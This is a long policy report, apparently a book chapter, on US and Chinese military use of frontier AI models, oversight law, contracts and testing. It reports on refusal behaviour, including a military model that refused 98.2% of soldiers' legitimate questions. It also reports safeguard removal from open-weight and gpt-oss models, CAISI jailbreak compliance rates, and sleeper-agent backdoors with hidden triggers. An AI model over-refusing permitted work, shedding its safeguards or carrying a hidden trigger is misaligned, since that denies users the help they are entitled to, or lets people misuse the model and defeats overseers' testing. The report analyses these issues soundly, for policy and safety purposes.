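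DeepSeek has separate terms for using its models on its servers. The version updated in March (DeepSeek, 2026) bans illegal uses and "dangerous purposes" that could seriously harm people or society, but doesn't list military use among its restrictions. These terms matter little to a military unit that runs the models itself.

### What outsiders can see and test

China publishes a surprising amount of detail about its military AI purchases. A PLA notice can include the model, its task and the network it will run on. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) analyses thousands of public requests from 2023 and 2024, for uses ranging from decision support to combining sensor data. The Pentagon has released comparable detail about some uses of its frontier models only after journalists or a supplier sued.

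Procurement notices don't answer the most important safety questions, though. They describe what a unit wants and sometimes what it paid, but seldom how the system performed. China appears to have no equivalent of the Anthropic court record or The Intercept's contracts. Its legislators and journalists have little independent power to demand such records, so foreign researchers have to piece together what they can from purchase requests and academic papers.

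Open weights make it easier for outsiders to red-team a model, because foreign testers can attack the same base model that a PLA contractor downloads. Outsiders can't do this with Claude Gov. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, evaluated a recent Zhipu model and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far, according to the foreword to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee.

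They can't test the contractor's modified version, and the modifications may matter a great deal. According to the House report's foreword, stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. Distillation can have a similar effect unintentionally. Anthropic told Reuters that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. This is likely if the researchers copy only the answers they need.

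Some Chinese military analysts see openness as a risk too. They fear that exposed code could help an enemy manipulate a model or leak data from it. Supporters of wide deployment propose verification, hidden watermarks and stronger authentication in response. These would help a unit control access and trace copies, but they wouldn't stop an authorised copy from giving bad advice.

### Who answers to whom

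The PLA's public doctrine holds commanders responsible for what AI systems do. Lim found that the number of PLA Daily articles asserting a commander's final authority or responsibility rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Much of that rise reflects growth in coverage, because articles connecting AI with command roughly tripled. Still, PLA Daily has never abandoned the principle, and it gives a good reason: an algorithm can't bear responsibility for war.

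DeepSeek's terms also leave responsibility with the user. Its old licence made users accountable for the model's output, and the MIT License disclaims any warranty. A PLA unit with a faulty system might blame the integrator, but the public record doesn't show what liability integrators accept. Above the commander, responsibility runs up to the Central Military Commission and Xi, and nobody outside that chain can make anyone in it explain a mistake.

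By August 2026 the commission had shrunk from seven members to two. Investigators had removed its most experienced commanders, leaving only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline officer. CSET researchers have suggested that China's leaders distrust the PLA's officers and may hope that AI will make up for their weaknesses. Lim answers that PLA Daily, the PLA's own newspaper, doesn't support replacing commanders with machines. But the newspaper prints only what the PLA allows, so his evidence shows the PLA's public position, which may differ from what Xi or individual officers think.

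Purges may also distort the information that AI systems depend on. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that subordinates filter intelligence to suit the leadership. Lim points out that disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025 warned officers against faking readiness and training results. A decision-support model given such reports would reproduce their errors, and a sycophantic one might make those errors more convincing.

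Lim found no PLA Daily article that linked pressure to misreport with bad data for military AI, although the newspaper often discusses each problem separately. Officers probably can't publish the connection because it would mean criticising Xi's campaign, though they may simply not have noticed it. Misreporting would do less harm to systems trained mainly on radar or sonar data, which doesn't depend on officers being honest about their units.

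### How fused is the system?

The House report, from the committees' Republican chairmen, describes a tightly connected system in which Chinese developers increasingly "answer to Beijing" and open-weight releases are part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent. Its main evidence of direct contact is that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not report what anyone discussed.

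McFaul and colleagues at CSET concluded that private companies play a substantial role in military procurement, but they couldn't tell whether the fusion policy had caused this. Private firms might be bidding simply because the army has money and their civilian markets are crowded. Companies in each of CSET's three categories won 61% to 63% of the contracts they were known to have bid for, which suggests real competition. But the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so many losing bids are missing. State-owned companies also kept the largest contracts.

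Some private suppliers sell the PLA complete military systems, not just parts or office software. Defense One (2025) described Tengden's TB-001, a large drone similar to the American Reaper, as one of the first known examples from a company that wasn't state-owned. A deal like that is much better evidence of cooperation than a procurement notice that specifies DeepSeek, because a company has to choose to build a large military drone.

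The use of a model is weak evidence of its developer's loyalties. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, and told the House investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA contractor can also use Qwen without doing either. A US official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military. If true, that would be real fusion, but the procurement notices alone don't prove it.

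A company's reluctance may not matter much either. The drone maker DJI says it opposes the use of its products in combat, yet CSET researchers found documents in which the PLA requested DJI drones. In this sense, fusion lets the army use the civilian economy whether or not each company wants to help. This may be worse for safety than close cooperation, because a developer that doesn't know about a military use can't test for it or warn about known faults.

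### Is the United States moving the same way?

American defence officials have spent years trying to get the quick access to civilian technology that Chinese fusion promises. McFaul and colleagues call China's private suppliers "nontraditional vendors", a term from a Pentagon advisory board that wanted more such suppliers in the United States. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* relays an argument by CSET researchers that subsidies and tax breaks help Chinese companies adapt civilian products for the army, while American acquisition has long moved at a "glacial pace". Such comparisons put pressure on the Pentagon to copy at least part of the Chinese approach.

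The United States has already copied some of China's military-civil fusion. OpenAI's contract places company engineers at combatant commands. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned senior technology figures, including executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as reserve officers. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models and his threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude are also moves toward closer integration. A Chinese official defending fusion could reasonably object that the same closeness between the military and AI companies is treated as alarming only in China.

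The American and Chinese systems are most alike in who limits the military's use of AI. Under "any lawful use" terms, the American military sets its own limits, as the PLA does. If it runs an open-weight model, its technical position is much the same as that of a PLA unit running DeepSeek on its own servers. Its legal position differs because American commanders work under statutes that Congress can change and courts can interpret, though secrecy may keep Congress and the courts from reviewing many uses.

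The United States and China differ most in what a company can do when it disagrees with the military. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in public and sue. The Pentagon still got frontier models, but the dispute made contract terms, test procedures and official errors public. The closest known Chinese parallel is the line about military use in DeepSeek's old licence, which the company removed without explanation.

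## The case for limits set by law and checked by independent bodies

Anthropic and Hegseth argued about whether a company or a defence secretary should decide what military AI may do. Some lawyers and civil liberties researchers think neither should decide it alone. They want legislatures to write the limits, because military AI affects many people who have no say in a contract. They also want a body outside the company and the chain of command to check that the military respects those limits. A law could also apply to models that no supplier's terms cover, such as an open-weight model that an army downloads and runs itself.

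### Regulation by contract

Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government procurement at George Washington University, makes the most detailed argument for this view. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she objects that private agreements now set rules that should be set by statute, a practice she calls "regulation by contract".

Her first objection is that a contract binds only the parties that sign it. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance applies to OpenAI's system, so an analyst blocked by it could switch to another company's model with looser terms. Integrators add further contracts, and each binds only its own signers.

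The government is also the first to interpret the terms. The Pentagon promised OpenAI that it would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws". If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign smuggling ring and the answer included profiles of forty Americans who had phoned its members, the Pentagon's lawyers could reasonably call the profiles incidental, and OpenAI might never hear about them. Tillipman warns that without a definition of surveillance, the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition". OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, which ought to protect it if the Pentagon later loosens its rules, but Tillipman points out that the public can't assess how this provision works without the full agreement.

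A company that discovers a breach will usually get a remedy too late. It can start a dispute, which may take months or years and normally ends in financial compensation. It can try to terminate the contract, but the forbidden use has already happened, and termination also ends all the uses nobody objects to. Termination may not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran campaign, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

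Tillipman has more hope for OpenAI's safety stack, which might block a forbidden use as it happens. But she asks what would prevail if the stack blocked a lawful use, and Hegseth's January memo suggests the Pentagon would expect to win. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safeguard therefore depends partly on how much interference the government will tolerate.

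OpenAI added its surveillance wording after users boycotted the company and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Altman announced the change by posting an internal memo on X. No legislator voted on the change, and the next company to sign such a deal may not face a boycott.

Still, OpenAI obtained a limit on the use of purchased personal data that Congress has not enacted. If the Pentagon dropped all such terms before Congress acted, Americans would have less protection than they do now. Tillipman's argument is therefore a good reason to add statutes, but not to give up contractual limits in the meantime.

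### Independent checks

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, recommends checks at every stage, from buying and training an AI system to refining and deploying it. In the center's report, Toh and Ayoub say the military should establish whether a system fills a real gap in its capabilities, and test whether it is safe, effective and compatible with people's rights. They doubt that the Pentagon always has the data to do this, because suppliers treat so much about their systems as proprietary.

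Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, were hard to repair, and failed against fairly basic electronic jamming. The damage was limited because Ukraine didn't rely on them much. An army that had reorganised itself around such drones would have suffered far more.

Toh and Ayoub also object that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on acquiring, testing and overseeing the products they sell. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, goes further in her criticism of the July 2025 contracts, which asked developers to forecast the risks of their own models. According to the AI Now Institute, she sees both a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies settle questions of risk that may lead to deaths. She prefers independent assessment.

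Khlaaf's worry becomes serious when nobody in government knows enough to disagree with a company's forecast. An independent assessor would need access to the model, and only the government can grant that access on a classified network.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, in effect since January 25, 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires rigorous testing. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

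The directive leaves a lot open. Michael Horowitz, whose office was then responsible for it, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". A spokesperson declined to comment when DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the reviewers are.

The directive also does little about language models. It contains no specific protocols for testing AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Rosen, who runs a technology policy programme at Oxford, writes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that software which suggests targets to a human can fall below the directive's threshold, even though people may die as a result. Claude's reported work on targets in Iran was probably of this kind. Rosen also points out that the directive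 is internal policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking Congress.

### Two presidential memoranda

In October 2024 President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, with a framework of rules for military and intelligence agencies. The framework banned some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, keep a human in charge and list the use in an annual inventory, though they could waive some of these requirements.

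On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new one tells agencies to adopt frontier models without delay and to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

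The new memorandum also sets safety requirements, calling for reliable and controllable systems, standard testing methods and a test range. It forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, dismissed the memorandum's references to constitutional rights as lip service. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Horowitz, who served in the Biden administration, found more continuity than change. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, noted that the ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't settle who decides what is unlawful.

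Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, warned that the result might radically change the American approach to AI in war, while Horowitz thought an update made sense after so much technical progress. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on American troops, and raised the possibility of an enemy deliberately triggering such an accident in hastily fielded systems. The deadline passed in early September, but by early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published the update.

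### What Congress has passed and what it is considering

Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, which makes it one of the few reliable ways to pass AI legislation. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that the act for fiscal year 2026 had nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption. The act also required the Pentagon to form a team to assess and oversee AI models by June 2026, and to have a department-wide assessment framework by June 2027. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and ethical use (AI Law Wiki, *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*). "Any lawful use" clauses were due in contracts by July 2026, so the Pentagon was to settle the terms of use almost a year before it had a common way to assess the models.

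Another provision created a committee to consider the military implications of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Under the statutory text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the committee's members are senior figures such as the deputy secretary and the service vice chiefs. They know the military's needs but are poorly placed to act as an outside check on it.

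The bill for fiscal year 2027 could do more. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. The Senate committee's version would write the 2023 directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also require that human operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

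The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The Pentagon's operational test office would check whether systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. This would add to the office's work, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

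The text has support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by senior Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. Senator Mark Kelly, another Democrat, added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It left out a proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, and the draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic bills.

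A separate Senate bill, S. 4656, shows how a law could close some of the gaps between contracts. In the text published by GovInfo, a "covered contract" includes agreements for training, fine-tuning, evaluation, hosting and integration, so a company such as Palantir wouldn't be exempt just because it hadn't trained the model.

### Military exemptions in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells such a system for civilian work must still meet the act's ordinary duties for suppliers, but the military's own use stays exempt. The act would cover a Mistral product sold to both banks and the French army as a commercial product, but it probably wouldn't cover a version made solely for the army. Safety testing that Mistral does for its civilian customers may help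 the army too, though it wouldn't cover the army's data or missions.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and developers can make redactions to protect national security. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Pentagon could therefore, in principle, use a contract to override a duty imposed by California's legislature, which is nearly the opposite of what Tillipman wants.

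There are sensible reasons for the European and Californian exemptions. The EU has limited authority over its members' national security, and a state can't run the US armed forces. But the exemptions leave military use to national law, and the US Congress has so far required little that is specific to AI.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies must monitor their own controls and submit to independent audits (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*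 reports that the accord is "morally binding" but creates no legal duty, although the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month.

Four of the six companies (Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) also signed the May agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, according to NTD's *Pentagon Forges Partnership With Leading AI Companies* (2026). The accord does not appear to place extra duties on them as military suppliers or give auditors a right to access classified systems.

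An auditor hired by a company can normally inspect only what the company can see. If the Pentagon runs a model as it ran Claude, the company has no prompts or logs from the classified network to hand over. OpenAI may have more to show, because it has kept its own safety stack and its staff with security clearances work with the military, but an auditor would still need a clearance and the Pentagon's permission. Auditors could usefully check how a company trains and tests a model before delivery. They probably won't see how the military uses it unless the standards the White House is preparing provide for that.

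### Is legislation too slow?

Developers release new models every few months, while Congress can take years to pass a law. In 2023, members of both parties sought to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons, and three years later a similar ban was still in a draft. A law that set detailed tests for 2023 models would now be badly out of date.

Legislators can avoid much of this problem by regulating the process. A duty to test each new version, keep records and report accidents would apply to next year's model as well as this year's. The executive can be slow too, and the Pentagon took more than ten years to revise Directive 3000.09. The executive can also drop its rules as easily as it makes them. Biden's framework lasted less than twenty months.

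Officials may also go ahead without Congress. Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes, and setting it up requires legislation. But according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the officials in charge wrote in a November 30 memo that if Congress didn't act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Slow legislation is a real weakness, but waiting for the technology to settle would leave the Pentagon to make the important decisions first.

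### Secret uses and existing law

Public rules are harder to apply to secret operations. A commander can't publish the targets a model suggested yesterday, and a published list of a model's faults might help an enemy. Some oversight is bound to be classified. Defense One reported, for example, that the process for deciding which frontier models a June executive order covers is secret.

American surveillance law shows that public rules can govern secret work, and how they can fail. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 is public, and a special court applies it in closed hearings. In 2006 that court approved the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, under a reading of the law that the public didn't learn about until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013. A federal appeals court rejected that reading in 2015, and Congress ended the programme the same year. Judges with full security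 clearances had let it run for years after hearing only the government's side. Independent inspectors of military AI would need access to secret material and a way to tell Congress when officials were interpreting the law too broadly.

Defenders of "any lawful use" reply that plenty of law already applies. Tillipman accepts that the Fourth Amendment and the surveillance statutes constrain the government regardless of its contracts. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians whether a person or a program picks the target. This is a good answer to the claim that the clause puts the military above the law.

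Existing law is a weaker answer where it was written for slower tools. The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions, but they don't specify how often a targeting model may be wrong or how long an officer must spend checking it. On surveillance, Toh and Ayoub report that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought smartphone location data. They think much of the information about Americans in such purchases should require a warrant. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying much of this data without a warrant, but that Congress ended without a Senate vote on it.

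Horowitz questions the whole approach because parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets. Courts can at least enforce statutes, whereas Trump's memorandum states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. But people usually can't sue over secret surveillance unless they show that it has affected them, and most have no way to find out.

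## Who tests the model, and for what

Even if Congress required testing by law, someone would still have to know how to test a military model. The developer knows how it trained the model and which faults its researchers have found. The military knows what it wants the model to do and holds the classified documents that a realistic test would need. An outside laboratory is neither selling the model nor planning to use it, but it usually lacks both kinds of knowledge until the developer and the military share them.

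DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, from August 2025, reports two specialists' views on the problem. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said independent assessment of a company's claims has long been required for military and safety-critical systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought confidence would come from companies sharing their internal test results and the government running its own tests. He added that the government could do far more if it had the model's weights. Anthropic told the reporter that it didn't share them.

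### What the lawsuit revealed about testing Claude

The buyer does most of the military testing, at least for Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon and cloud providers evaluate each new version without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. The testers compare Claude's answers with people's, which is sensible because the staff officer whose work Claude might do also makes mistakes. But the court's order doesn't give the number of prompts, the error rates or the pass mark.

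The account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had been accused of being a potential saboteur, so it had a reason to describe its customer's tests as thorough. However, the government's lawyers relied on the same description in their own argument, which makes it more credible than the company's word alone.

Emil Michael had warned of "drift" and hidden biases in Claude, but the Pentagon put nothing in the administrative record about its ability to test new models, or about why those tests would miss such faults. The fear of a poisoned update looks exaggerated if the tests can catch a fault that a developer plants on purpose, and if they can't, the Pentagon has the same problem with OpenAI and Google. Judge Lin observed that many defence technology vendors could add unwanted functions to an update undetected.

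Language models are harder to test than ordinary software. Khlaaf warned about "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular cue changes their behavior. A tester who doesn't know the cue could run thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong.

### Secure networks and correct answers

Security is the best-documented part of Pentagon testing. A former defence official told Tucker that a model bound for GenAI.mil has to satisfy the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency (NSA). The first builds the computing environment, and the NSA looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. For ChatGPT Mil, this testing and the rest of the preparation began in February 2026 and finished at the end of August, nearly two months later than OpenAI had expected.

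The Impact Level 5 approval that Vincent reports for all three models on the portal also concerns security. It doesn't certify accuracy, so an approved model such as ChatGPT could still summarise a maintenance log incorrectly, for example by including a spare part that doesn't exist.

OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they didn't want to use the portal's models for combat, which lowers the stakes. Khlaaf answers that administrative work feeds into more important decisions, so small errors may accumulate. For example, a chatbot might misread a supply report and overstate a unit's stock of artillery shells. That wouldn't be a combat use of AI, but a planner might still rely on the number.

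The Pentagon has disclosed much less about whether the models' answers are good. After it announced four awards in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, how it had checked the models for defence use before choosing them. An official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during the prototype work and was "exercising risk management practices", but declined to say more. Shanahan called the reply a missed opportunity, because the official could simply have promised to work with the companies on testing.

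The official's position is defensible because a prototype contract can give a buyer enough access to run tests, so requiring full results beforehand might be circular. But the official didn't explain in the reply who would test the models or what result would stop a project. Khlaaf also doubted that there was time for a proper assessment before the awards, and judged from public results that the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems.

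Her example was xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Adolf Hitler. She attributed this to a change in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places ahead of a user's request. xAI didn't need to train a new model to change Grok's behaviour that much. A useful evaluation therefore has to cover the instructions and filters as well as the weights, and somebody has to repeat it when any of these change.

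### Methods the government has described

The Pentagon has a plausible method for testing language models' answers. In February 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale AI, which prepares data for training and testing models, to develop an evaluation framework. Under the plan, military staff would write questions with good answers, and several layers of reviewers would check each pair. The testers would withhold the set from developers so that no model could train on it. They could then score every new model on the same questions and see where it began to fail.

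This works well when a question has a correct answer, such as what doctrine requires at a river crossing, but less well for an operational plan, where two experienced colonels may disagree about what makes a good one. A Pentagon manual issued in December 2024 covers the next stage, operational testing, in which testers try AI-enabled systems under conditions close to those in the field. The department doesn't appear to have published scores for any of its frontier models from either kind of testing.

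On the civilian side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It works on testing methods with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models.

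CAISI's tests are useful to a defence official deciding whether to let a model onto a network, but they reveal little about whether the model would give a logistics officer the right answer. They mostly measure the harm a model could help an attacker do, and CAISI's published work doesn't appear to include tests on military planning or targeting.

The NSA has classified knowledge that CAISI's unclassified tests can't use. It has taken a key role in a new government programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). But the programme is voluntary, and the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part.

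### Cuts to the Pentagon's testers

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's sponsors would judge whether the weapon worked. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function the law didn't require. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) bases the order on an internal review that had found redundant work slowing the delivery of good systems to troops. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

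Estimates of the cut differ because they use different baselines. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) measured it against the 94 people then working at the office, including military staff, and put it at more than half. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* counted authorised civilian posts, which fell by about three-quarters, from 126 to 30. Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days.

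The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO accepted that the changes had streamlined some processes, but found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Defense News reported that in February 2026 they were overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast acquisition route that skips many usual steps. Some staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

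That August, senators complained in a letter that the Pentagon had still given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). By the end of the month, the department had also decided to stop publishing its weapons testing reports, according to Terrill (2026).

The cuts matter less for frontier models on their own than for the larger systems that contractors build them into, such as those that propose targets or direct drones. The office mainly oversees weapons programmes, and there is no public sign that it ever tested Claude or ChatGPT Mil. A realistic trial of a larger system can reveal problems that a list of prompts can't, including whether tired operators stop checking its suggestions.

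A smaller office is more directly responsible for AI. In 2022 the Pentagon put it in charge of overseeing responsible use of the technology across the military. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to another GAO review reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### From eighteen months to three

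In his January 2026 memo, Hegseth made speed a goal in itself by calling his 30-day target for new models "a primary procurement criterion" (Department of War, 2026). He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying, "we are blowing up these barriers." He wrote in the memo that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model won't reliably do what people intend.

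Delay does harm too, but the memo provides no way to compare that harm with the harm from a bad release. Officials must track deployment speed every month, but nobody has to report wrong answers, and project funding will depend largely on figures for usage and mission impact. Because the board can waive only non-statutory requirements, it couldn't waive testing rules written by Congress, which is a strong practical argument for putting those rules in law.

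KSL's *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, a Reuters story from May 2026, reported that, according to "newer AI entrants", getting onto secret and top-secret networks now took less than three months instead of 18 or more. The claim seems to go back to one person, Tyler Saltsman, chief executive of the start-up EdgeRunner AI. In April, Reuters' *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026) had quoted him as saying that the military had told his company it could reach Impact Level 6 within three months. That was a forecast for one small supplier, and neither story shows that anybody had yet completed the process in that time.

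The old figure has better support. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its top-secret cloud. The Pentagon could save a year without dropping any tests if most of that time was spent waiting for approval, but the saving is more worrying if the time was spent on evaluation. No public breakdown shows how the time was spent.

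The Pentagon compared models in a hurry when it looked for a replacement for Claude. The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that tests began three days after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. The Pentagon asked 25 "power users", heavy users of its existing AI tools in five regional commands, to try models from OpenAI, Google and others on a platform separate from Maven. The models answered the same prompts differently, and the testers got better results by adapting the prompts to each model. The official who described the exercise wouldn't share any metrics.

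Experienced users are good at noticing whether a tool helps them. But the exercise seems to have measured preference as much as accuracy, and many users can like a wrong answer if it is fluent. Michael's later account to Vincent had the same weakness. He said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no error rate for any of them.

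### Why public safety results may not carry over

When DefenseScoop asked about testing for the military, Anthropic pointed to public rankings in which Claude resisted jailbreaks well and seldom made things up. Those results are evidence about commercial Claude, but a military customer may get a different version.

Claude Gov refuses less, and its monitor can't intervene. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had also lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems. If a developer tested its public model with the filters on, the published score is for a combination of model and filters that the military isn't using. Fine-tuning and connections to other systems make the military's version differ even more from the one tested.

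A model that tests well in one setting may do badly in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. It might do badly in the tropics, and repeatedly adjusting it to pass the European tests could make it worse there. The paper is an argument about weapons and contains no measurements, but a language model could easily have the same problem. For example, one tuned and tested on tidy headquarters reports may struggle with a garbled radio transcript.

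Users' experience may not carry over from one model to another either. Scientific American points out that each model fails in its own way, so staff who had learned what to check in Claude's answers had to learn this again for its replacement. Public test results can't replace a test of the version that goes into service, but they are still worth reading, because a base model that often invents sources will probably still do so after military tuning.

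### Three experiments on military tasks

Researchers outside government have begun to measure how language models respond to military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald et al., 2026), a paper from EdgeRunner AI, reports tests of 31 public models and three military ones. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the test questions, which were ones a soldier might legitimately ask. One model refused 98.2% of the questions outright, the highest rate in the study. Some models also deflected questions without refusing, in up to 21.3% of cases.

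The team then altered a military-tuned version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to suppress its refusals. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points, while its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. EdgeRunner sells models to the military, so it benefits from showing that civilian ones are unhelpful. The refusal test also counts answers without checking whether they are correct. But the experiment shows that a buyer can remove a safeguard with only a small loss of performance on other tasks.

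Escalation is harder to score because there is often no agreed right answer. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about crises, interventions, alliances and cooperation. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven treated countries differently to some degree, often recommending less forceful action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. An officer who asked a model what an adversary was likely to do could therefore get a misleadingly mild answer.

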